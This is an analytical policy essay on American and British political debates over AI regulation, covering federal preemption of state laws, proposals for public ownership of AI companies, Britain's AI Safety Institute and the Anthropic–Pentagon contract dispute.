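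Boyd tests these reactions on particular cases. A churchgoer learns that an AI system wrote the sermon. Celeste, who is 66 and twice divorced, prefers a chatbot called Max to the men she has dated, while her son worries that love should involve compromise. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in Louisiana, was preparing for a parole hearing when prison officials told him that an algorithm's risk score had made him ineligible. His good record in prison could not change the score. But Boyd does not conclude that AI is bad for people in general, and he also describes a blind student at Notre Dame who uses it to study mathematics and understand her surroundings.

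The cases lead to different policies, though the council declines to recommend any. Boyd sees an emerging consensus that companies should not sell AI companions to children. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and a Democratic colleague had already introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban them for minors. Boyd leaves Celeste's case open, asking where to draw the line for adults and why. A small-government conservative could find the Louisiana case the easiest, because a right to have a person decide on parole restricts only the government.

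Repugnance is less useful for frontier AI itself. People can recoil from a machine-written sermon because they can picture it, but there is nothing disgusting about a large training run. Repugnance also doesn't help determine whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Kass's reasoning does bear on superintelligence, since Boyd opposes people in Silicon Valley who look forward to machines that will replace or merge with humans. Compact noted how easily someone could use the document to argue for a ban on superintelligence. There is a precedent in Kass's council, which began with moral unease about cloning and recommended a federal ban in 2002. Its members unanimously opposed cloning to produce children, and a majority of ten recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for research.

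The American Conservative argues, without relying on disgust, that conservatives want to keep their values and institutions and should be wary of swift and radical change whatever its source. Few things are likely to bring faster change than AI, and some of the people building it say they understand and control it less as it improves. The magazine is suspicious of a company that warns of disaster while preparing to sell shares to the public, but it considers dismissing the warnings "sheer recklessness". It does not say which laws it wants.

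The magazine's reasoning supports slowing AI down more clearly than banning it, because institutions can adapt to gradual change. It also counts against a government crash programme, which would change society as quickly as one run by companies. But an American slowdown would not protect the country's institutions if China kept going, so the magazine needs to answer the rationale it criticizes.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, offers another way to reconcile liberty with restrictions on AI. Its *Expert Insights* argues that liberty without order leads to anarchy, and that government protects liberty from AI by establishing order. Most classical liberals would accept this for courts and police. But the institute applies it to systems that limit people's ability to think for themselves, and a government that decides which systems do that would have a great deal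 of influence over opinion. *Expert Insights* also warns, correctly, that order without liberty leads to tyranny, but this does not help anyone decide where order should end.

### One federal rule or fifty state ones

Conservatives who want AI developers left alone also disagree about preemption, in which a federal rule stops states from making or enforcing their own. Both sides appeal to limited government. Supporters want to free companies from fifty sets of rules, while opponents say that Washington should not override the states.

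Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws have a good precedent. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from controlling fares, routes and services so that they could not bring back the rules it had just removed. State AI laws can also affect people in other states. A developer will not train a separate model for California, so Californian legislators can end up setting rules for customers in Texas who never voted for them.

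The technology industry also argues for preemption on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on preemption speeding up businesses' adoption of AI as much as the association assumes. Its president, Matt Schruers, gives the more convincing example of states that require online services to verify users' ages but restrict the collection of the personal information needed to do it.

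The strongest conservative opposition has come from state officials. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". He would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to them and have the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This is a reasonable division, but Fiefia's own bill does not quite follow it, since it would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. He withdrew the bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. He says states have had to act because Congress has not.

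The comparison of states to laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. A law on how local schools use chatbots meets that condition, but state safety rules for frontier developers do not. If the rules are too strict, people in other states lose access to useful products, and if they are too lax, those people may suffer a disaster.

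Republican leaders first tried to ban state AI regulation without replacing it. In May 2025 the House voted by a margin of one to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because it violated states' rights. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove it.

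In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas defended the moratorium and briefly agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a five-year version with exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. Tennessee had passed a law to stop people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices, and she feared that technology companies would go on exploiting children, artists and conservatives if states could not act before Congress did. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. The Republicans who broke with the leadership distrusted the companies, wanted to protect existing state laws, or objected to the federal government overriding the states. Few of them were defending AI regulation in general.

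Trump tried again that November, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as quoted in Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025). He also accused some states of trying to build left-wing ideology into AI models. On December 11 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican who wanted his state to regulate AI, objected that an executive order cannot override state legislation.

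The broadband condition is awkward for conservatives who believe in federalism. In 2012, a group of mostly Republican-led states persuaded the Supreme Court that Washington could not threaten to withdraw all their existing Medicaid money if they refused to expand the programme. The sums in the AI order are much smaller, and the courts might allow it. But the condition still uses federal money to influence state law, which is what those states complained about.

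No federal statute had preempted state AI laws by early December 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had replaced its act with a weaker law in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although the state had already postponed the act in 2025.

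The dispute in Congress has moved from whether to preempt state laws to what states would lose and Washington would gain. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia objected that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and in November Trahan proposed letting states keep stronger laws, known as floor preemption. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

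| Proposal | State AI laws | New federal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce most of them for ten years | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | States could not add duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | A regulator able to block dangerous models, with no binding safety standards |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor | States could keep laws stronger than the federal one | Not yet clear, because the full text is unpublished |
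| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal law would override them | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

A conservative who only wants fewer rules should prefer the moratorium, while one who fears concentrated power has reason to prefer a floor. The Senate draft could disappoint both because it would replace many weak regulators with a single strong one. Whether that means less government depends on how often the federal regulator would use its power.

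A federal floor would also leave companies with much of the patchwork they complain about, and somebody would have to decide which state laws are stronger. An audit law might be stronger on deadlines but weaker on required tests. If a federal agency decides, it gains some control over the states, and if the courts decide, companies may wait years for an answer. Democrats take over the House in January and are likely to prefer the floor, so Republicans who want full preemption have probably missed their best chance for now.

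### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, supports neither the companies nor the administration's hands-off approach. In November 2025, he complained that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than all of AI (in the clip *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, RealAmericasVoice, 2025). Libertarians also often cite nail salons, but they conclude that the state should stop licensing them.

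On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for controls on AI and employs Boyd as its liaison to American religious groups, organized the event. Nearly 300 people attended. According to WKAR, they included clergy from several denominations, actors, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. In March, the institute had published 33 principles, which include keeping humans in charge of AI, preserving people's liberty and holding companies accountable.

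Bannon and Sanders agree that a few technology executives have too much power over a technology that will affect everyone, and that the public has good reason not to trust them. They also agree that the government should intervene. They disagree about almost everything it should do:

- Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and presented AI mainly as a matter of national power.
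- Sanders hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China, and to send Chinese nationals in American laboratories home.
- Sanders objects to companies developing AI for profit. Bannon's complaint is about the companies' arrogance and the freedom they have had.

The disagreement about China would be difficult to settle. Export controls could give Xi a reason to negotiate, so a tough policy on chips does not rule out a treaty. But verifying that both countries had paused would require an exchange of technical knowledge between inspectors, which Bannon opposes.

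Their alliance is more useful for stopping laws than for passing them. Socialists and nationalists can vote against a moratorium on state laws for different reasons, but to pass a ban or a licensing system, they would have to agree on a text. They would probably agree most easily on smaller measures, such as protection for employees who report dangers. According to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the event, but she is a Democrat, so her support did not show that the alliance had gained ground on the right.

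Some conservatives have joined Sanders reluctantly. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a writer who has spent years opposing Sanders on health care and climate policy shares his fears about lost jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. The writer, who helped the broadcaster Glenn Beck with a book about automation, says that as a supporter of limited government he hesitates to ask for new regulations, but that AI poses a challenge unlike any before it, which neither the market nor Congress can ignore. He is starting to make an exception for AI without giving up his general view of the state, and he worries that Congress might freeze innovation or write political values into AI systems.

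### The charge of inconsistency

Free-market conservatives accuse the rest of the right of abandoning its principles as soon as its own side took office. Townhall (2026) made this charge after reports that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares. It argued that the administration and Sanders both believe the state can guide the AI industry better than the market can. It concluded that if Republicans accept this while in power, the only economic principle they ever cared about was "who was in charge". Others criticized Vance. The economist Stephen Moore called him a "big-government RINO" (Republican in name only), and David McIntosh of the Club for Growth said that Hamilton and Friedman had both promoted free markets.

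The Washington Examiner argues that markets cannot supply the conditions they depend on. It compares free-market theory to the old joke about an economist who is stranded with a can of beans and proposes to assume a can opener. Friedman's theories may work well if one assumes strong families, shared morals and secure borders, but in the article's view politicians have to maintain these conditions rather than assume them. The article also points out that Hamilton wanted subsidies and tariffs long before such policies could be associated with Bernie Sanders.

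This shows that a conservative can support some state direction of the economy without being a socialist. It is also fair to Vance, who praised Khan while she was serving a Democratic president, so his views did not depend entirely on who was in charge. But it doesn't answer Friedman's main objection that officials are usually bad at directing industry and often serve special interests. A country may need strong families, but its government may not be able to produce them by choosing which AI companies to support. The article's examples, such as housing costs and low wages, also have little to do with whether officials can judge the safety of a frontier model.

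The charge of inconsistency is strongest against Republicans who condemned government direction of the economy as socialism under Biden and now accept it from Trump without explaining what has changed. It is weak against those who support testing or export controls for national defence, because conservatives made that exception to small government long before AI existed. It can also apply to free-market conservatives who spent years defending the states against the federal government and now want it to stop the states from regulating AI. They can answer that they always valued federalism as a means to economic freedom, but then they should not present preemption as a constitutional principle.

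A fair test is whether someone would give the same power to a government run by the other party. Some Republicans want a federal office to block dangerous models, but a Democratic president would probably appoint its head sooner or later. Some want Washington to override state laws, but a Democratic Congress could use the same authority to impose stricter rules on Texas and Florida.

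## Public ownership of AI companies

A federal stake in an AI company would pass from one president to the next, along with any votes it carries. Yet in 2026 Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman all spoke in favour of some kind of public ownership. They agree that the public should share in the profits from AI, but disagree on how much the state should own and whether it should help run the companies.

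### How Sanders's fund would work

In his New York Times article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that developers trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, code and conversations that generations of people had produced. He concluded that the public should own half of the companies, and introduced a bill to that effect on June 18.

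The U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes the transfer as a tax that companies would pay in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury. Someone who had owned 10% of the company would then own 5%. The rule covers every class of shares, so the fund would also get half of any special shares that give founders extra votes.

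The tax would apply to companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. A company such as Google would have 90 days to separate its AI business from its other businesses. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's size at $7 trillion. At their valuations that spring, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would have been worth about $909 billion, or 13% of that, so most of the fund would have to come from other companies, including chipmakers.

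Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but a company that later issued shares to investors or staff would have to give the fund an equal number. If it raised $10 billion to build a data centre, the fund's half of the company would gain about $5 billion in value at the other shareholders' expense, although the fund had contributed nothing. Frontier developers raise money often, so the repeated charge could discourage investment as much as the original tax.

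A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate the members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and no more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission would also choose as many company directors as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. Other shareholders could not sue them for putting these goals ahead of profit.

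Sanders says the public could use its votes to block harmful decisions and push for good ones. With half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but not pass one alone, since a tied vote normally fails. It would usually need only one friendly shareholder to pass a proposal.

Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average value, starting with direct payments to the public. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 a person. The source of the cash is less clear. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover the payments. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money in June, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends. The fund might have to pay out much less, or sell shares anyway, which would reduce its votes.

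AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reported that Sanders said the public would lose nothing if the AI boom ended. He is right about the fund, which would have got its shares for free. But he also points out that public pension funds already own a lot of company stock, and the transfer would immediately halve their share of every AI business it covered.

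The bill has a single sponsor, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), and it will lapse in January unless someone reintroduces it in the new Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge it in court. They would probably argue that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

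### Trump's talks, OpenAI's offer and Intel

Trump prefers stakes that companies agree to give. In June he said such an arrangement would be almost "a partnership with the American public". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into "Trump accounts" for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund like Norway's. Vance said that Trump favoured "pre-distribution" over handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Pre-distribution usually means giving people assets early, so that the state needs to tax and redistribute less later.

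In early July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Altman suggested that other leading developers should contribute similar stakes. The White House had published no details by the end of the month, so outsiders could not tell whether any shares would carry voting rights.

OpenAI's funding round in March valued the company at $852 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). At that price, and with about 340 million people in the United States, the two stakes compare as follows:

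| | 5% of OpenAI | 50% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
| Value per person | About $125 | About $1,250 |
| Yearly payment per person, if a fund pays out 5% | About $6 | About $63 |

Six dollars a year would make no difference to a household. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the smaller stake would pay each person only about $63 a year. The offer therefore makes little sense if its only purpose is to support people, unless many other companies join in.

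The usual precedent for public ownership of AI companies is the government's stake in Intel. In August 2025, Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive to resign, and days later announced that the government would take about 10% of the company. In return, the Commerce Department agreed to provide up to $8.9 billion, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The money came from grants already awarded to Intel. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it has little formal control. By contrast, its "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions but gives it no comparable share of the profits.

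By December 2026 Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post "maybe I should do it", but had not raised the idea with the company. Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Trump worried that people might accuse the government of insider trading.

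### Which reasons require votes

Supporters of these schemes give several reasons for public ownership, and companies may have a further reason of their own. Few of these reasons require the state to have both income and votes:

| Reason | Does the state need income from shares? | Does it need votes? |
|---|---|---|
| A return on the knowledge used to train models | Yes | No |
| Compensation for lost jobs | Yes | No |
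| Democratic control of a dangerous technology | No | Yes, or a legal power that does the same work |
| National strength | No; the company may need money from the state | At most a veto, for example over a move abroad |
| Political protection for the company | It helps, by giving officials a reason to protect the company | No, and the company would rather they had none |

The argument about knowledge comes closest to one that a supporter of limited government could accept. In 1797, Thomas Paine argued that the earth was originally common property, so landowners owed everyone else a rent. He wanted the rent to fund a £15 payment to every person who turned 21. Alaska has done something similar with its oil revenue. Voters created the state's fund in 1976, under a Republican governor, and it has paid residents a dividend for decades without running an oil company. Someone who agrees with Paine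 could support an AI fund that had no votes in the companies it invested in.

But knowledge, unlike Alaska's oil, is not used up. A book is still available to every reader after a developer has trained a model on it. If the developer copied the book illegally, it owes money to the author rather than to the public. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle such a claim. Sanders also says that AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, yet his fund would pay only Americans.

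If AI replaces a large number of workers, AI companies will probably become more valuable, so a fund that held their shares would grow when people needed it most, unlike the revenue from a fixed tax. But an equal payment to everyone is a poor way to help the people who have lost their jobs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies that would support displaced workers without making the state an owner. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread AI-related disruption to the labour market as of July.

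Votes matter for controlling a dangerous technology, but the state can get them without owning half of a company. In 2021, a Chinese state-backed investor bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got a seat on its board. A law can also limit a company in which the state owns nothing. Fortune (2026) quotes Sanders as saying that Americans should be able to "stop what's bad" and also share the gains. He treats these as separate goals, and Congress could pursue one without the other.

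National strength is a better reason for the government to help Intel, which was struggling, than to own part of OpenAI. Intel at least received government money, while OpenAI's proposal would give the government shares without payment.

AI companies could have several reasons to give the government shares. Townhall argues that OpenAI wants to avoid the pressure that the administration put on Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* mentions government contracts and friendship with Trump as possible motives. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit.

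Such insurance might be worth the price. Suppose a hostile administration could destroy a quarter of OpenAI's value. Giving away 5% of the company would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than 20 percentage points. Some companies will be willing to give shares to a government that can threaten them in this way, and calling such gifts entirely voluntary is misleading.

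### Objections from supporters of markets

David Sacks, the White House's outside adviser on AI, has warned against "Central Government AI". Under Sanders's plan, one commission would have half the votes at every large American developer, and it could use them to influence what the models tell people about politics. Users who disliked the result would have few American alternatives. Small nonvoting stakes are less dangerous in this respect. But the warning also applies to the administration that Sacks advises, because a government can pressure a developer through contracts and export licences as well as through its board.

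Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee and should not have a stake in the teams. He also objected that the administration had acquired holdings in 41 companies without approval from Congress. By contrast, Congress authorized the government's purchases of bank shares in the 2008 financial crisis.

Sanders's plan is procedurally better than Trump's because it would need a vote in Congress and would treat every company above the threshold alike. Equal treatment also makes it less vulnerable to Thierer's objection that officials cannot know which companies deserve support. Someone who objects mainly to arbitrary government could therefore find Trump's small negotiated stakes worse than Sanders's very large compulsory ones. A believer in property rights would conclude the opposite, since Sanders would take half of a company without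 paying for it.

American Action Forum expects companies to use their government directors to get contracts and to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. It also wrongly says that common ownership of competing companies is generally illegal. Index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The law it cites, section 8 of the Clayton Act, stops the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competitors. Sanders could comply by appointing different people to each board, but they would all have the same goals and answer to the same commission.

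Other critics accuse Republicans of inconsistency, a charge Townhall had already made from the right. Techdirt, a critic of Trump, complains that Republicans call Democrats communists while their own president demands shares in private companies. It also faults venture capitalists who condemned Biden's mild AI policies as a threat to the industry and now say nothing. The complaint is fair, but Techdirt exaggerates when it calls Trump's demand far worse than anything a Democrat has proposed. Three weeks earlier, Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Senate Democrats, had proposed taking ten times as much by law. Techdirt is more useful when it asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if share prices fell.

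### The left's doubts about the state as owner

The national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further than Sanders in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and says "oligarchs" cannot be left in charge of it. His first example is a bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

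Ackerman also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic who has put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10% and continues to work there. Ackerman says people outside the companies cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise share prices. He thinks the people in charge do not deserve the public's trust in either case.

According to Futurism, even Altman said in March that it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, though he thought this unlikely to happen on the current path. But distrust of private owners is not enough to justify public ownership. Ackerman was one of the Guardian journalists who reported on Edward Snowden's leaked documents, which showed that the NSA was secretly collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A civil libertarian could cite those documents against nationalization,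 because the same government would own the models and could more easily access their users' conversations, and no company could refuse to help it, as Anthropic refused.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor precedent for public ownership. The American government held a domestic monopoly on them and had built a stockpile of more than 31,000 by 1967. If it treated AI the same way, billionaires would lose control of the technology, but the arms race would continue.

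Full ownership might protect free speech better than half ownership. In 1995, the Supreme Court ruled that the passenger railway Amtrak must respect the First Amendment, because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A nationalized developer would probably have the same duty. Sanders's fund would appoint only half of a company's directors, and Congress did not create the companies, so the courts might treat them as private. Officials would then have great influence over the models without the constitutional limits that normally apply to a government.

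Socialists also have doubts about state ownership. Friedrich Engels joked that if a state takeover of the tobacco industry counted as socialism, Napoleon and Metternich would be among its founders. He thought workers in a state-owned company were still wage workers with a different employer. A socialist who agrees with him can deny that Trump's stakes have anything to do with socialism, because the stakes would make the state a partner of the billionaires.

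It also matters who the owner is. If Sanders's bill had become law in June, two Republican leaders would have drawn up all the lists of candidates for the commission, and Trump would have chosen from them. The bill's limit of four members from any one party would have restrained him somewhat. The bill also lets a president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but that protection may be weak. In 2025, Trump fired members of several federal commissions who had similar protection, and the Supreme Court let him keep them out of office while their lawsuits continued.

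Anarchists oppose state ownership regardless of who runs the state. In 1873, Mikhail Bakunin predicted that a state governing in the workers' name would produce a new ruling class of officials and experts. He remarked that people being beaten with a stick feel no better if it is called "the people's stick". Anarchists instead want workers to control what they make, or refuse to make it. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company let the contract expire.

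Nationalization could take away employees' power to refuse work. Federal employees may not strike, and Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers who did so in 1981. Refusal has limits even in private companies. Other contractors took over a drone project after Google left it, and a developer that loses its most worried researchers may become less careful. Anarchists have a good argument against giving the technology to the state, but no reliable way to stop a determined company from building it.

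### Whether the state would be a safer owner

A state that owns shares has more reason to be careful than a private investor. If a model causes a disaster, an investor loses at most the value of their shares, while the government also has to deal with the damage. The commission could therefore vote for safety tests that other shareholders would reject. But a state that regulates companies it partly owns also has a new reason to be lenient. A 2% stake in a company worth $3 trillion is worth $60 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that the government would gain a financial incentive to help such companies grow.

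For example, if delaying a dangerous model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion on a 5% stake and $43 billion on a 50% stake at the March valuation. Ownership could thus make the company more cautious and the regulator less so. The government would need voting shares to make the company more cautious, but a financial stake alone could weaken its regulation. A stake without votes, like the one in Intel, is therefore the worst arrangement for safety.

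The American government has had a similar conflict of interest before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics said that it put promotion first. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a separate body. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared American power plants, hospitals and water utilities under public and private ownership. It found that the public ones broke environmental laws more often and that regulators were less likely to penalize them. AI developers are very different from water utilities, but the finding is a reason not to assume that public owners will obey safety rules.

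The US government already earns money from one AI product that it regulates. Since January 2026, companies licensed to sell certain AI chips to China have had to give the government part of the proceeds, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). When officials refuse a licence on national security grounds, the government now also loses revenue.

Norway has managed the conflict better. It owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but since 1972 it has kept the company separate from the agencies that regulate the industry. Its sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, invests abroad and owns no more than 10% of any listed company, so it rarely owns much of a business that Norwegian officials regulate. Sanders's proposed fund would own half of companies that the American government regulates. His commission would be separate from any safety regulator, which would reduce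 the conflict, but Congress would both oversee the regulator and decide how to spend the fund's money.

The payments would give voters an interest in growth too. Sanders also wants to stop construction of new data centres nationwide to "give democracy a chance to catch up", according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. A halt does not require the state to own anything or to judge which models are dangerous. But it is a crude measure, because developers could keep training models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. The halt would also be harder to pass once his fund existed, because people who had come to rely on the payments would have a reason to vote against it. If investors expected the halt to reduce the value of AI companies by 40%, for example, the annual payment would fall from about $1,030 a person to about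 $620.

The bill could also hinder a slowdown, because it forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates how competing companies behave. Developers often say that they cannot slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. A shareholder with half the votes in every company could in theory slow them all at once, but the ban, which makes sense for prices, could also cover a joint pause. Congress would therefore have to write an exception for safety.

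Directors can also pay attention to safety without the state owning any shares. At a meeting on December 3, the companies in Trump's voluntary accord said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board review their compliance by January 31, according to CNA. The committees will have no public representatives, and a company can take back any power it gives them. A law could require public representatives and give the committees powers that companies can't revoke. Unlike state ownership, it would not give the government a financial interest in the release of more powerful models.

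## What governments that favour deregulation have done

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in Britain and Donald Trump's second administration both promised to leave AI companies largely alone. Neither passed a law on frontier AI, but both gave the state a role in how companies release the technology or who may use it. Britain's role depended on the companies' goodwill, while the American role has depended increasingly on officials' power over companies that disagree with them.

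### Britain's testing institute

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI regulator and left existing regulators to apply five general principles. In October he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. A week later, at the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, he launched the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million.

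The institute is part of a government department and was not created by an Act of Parliament. It cannot demand a model, delay a release or fine anyone. At Bletchley, the leading developers agreed that governments should test new models before release, but the agreement had no legal force, so ministers could only ask for access. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the developers had not given the institute pre-release access. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, partly together with its American counterpart. A company that dislikes the arrangement has no decision to challenge in court, but it can refuse to take part.

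Labour took office in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had introduced no bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. The institute has continued under the new government but has gained no power over developers. In Fukuyama's terms, Britain added a good deal of state capacity and almost no scope, so a classical liberal has little to object to except the cost.

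### The American plan to deregulate

Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and three days later he ordered his staff to write a plan to replace it. The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, contains more than 90 recommendations and describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". It instructs agencies to look for rules they could repeal and calls for the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under Biden. But it also recommends that the federal testing body examine frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers.

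The plan had no legal force, so nobody could sue over it until an agency acted on one of its recommendations. An order that Trump signed the same day had more effect. It directed agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and to make vendors pay to remove any that are not. Officials decide what counts as neutral for companies that sell to the government, while other companies can ignore the order. The administration opposed telling developers how to build models but was willing to do some of this through contracts.

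### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

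On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump and Hegseth announced their response on social media on February 27, and Hegseth made two formal designations under different laws on March 3.

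| Action | Legal basis | Whom it bound | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | The president's general authority over federal agencies | Every federal agency | A district court barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | None, as the government later conceded | Every company that sells to the military | The same court ruled it unlawful |
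| Designation under a 2010 procurement law | Section 3252 of title 10 | Suppliers of national-security systems | The same court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law | Section 4713 of title 41 | Defence contractors, in their work for the department | An appeals panel upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the measures could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even if the figure were only $2 billion, Anthropic would have stood to lose about 20 times as much from the government's retaliation as from losing the agreement, which is all an ordinary customer could have threatened.

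### Two courts, two laws

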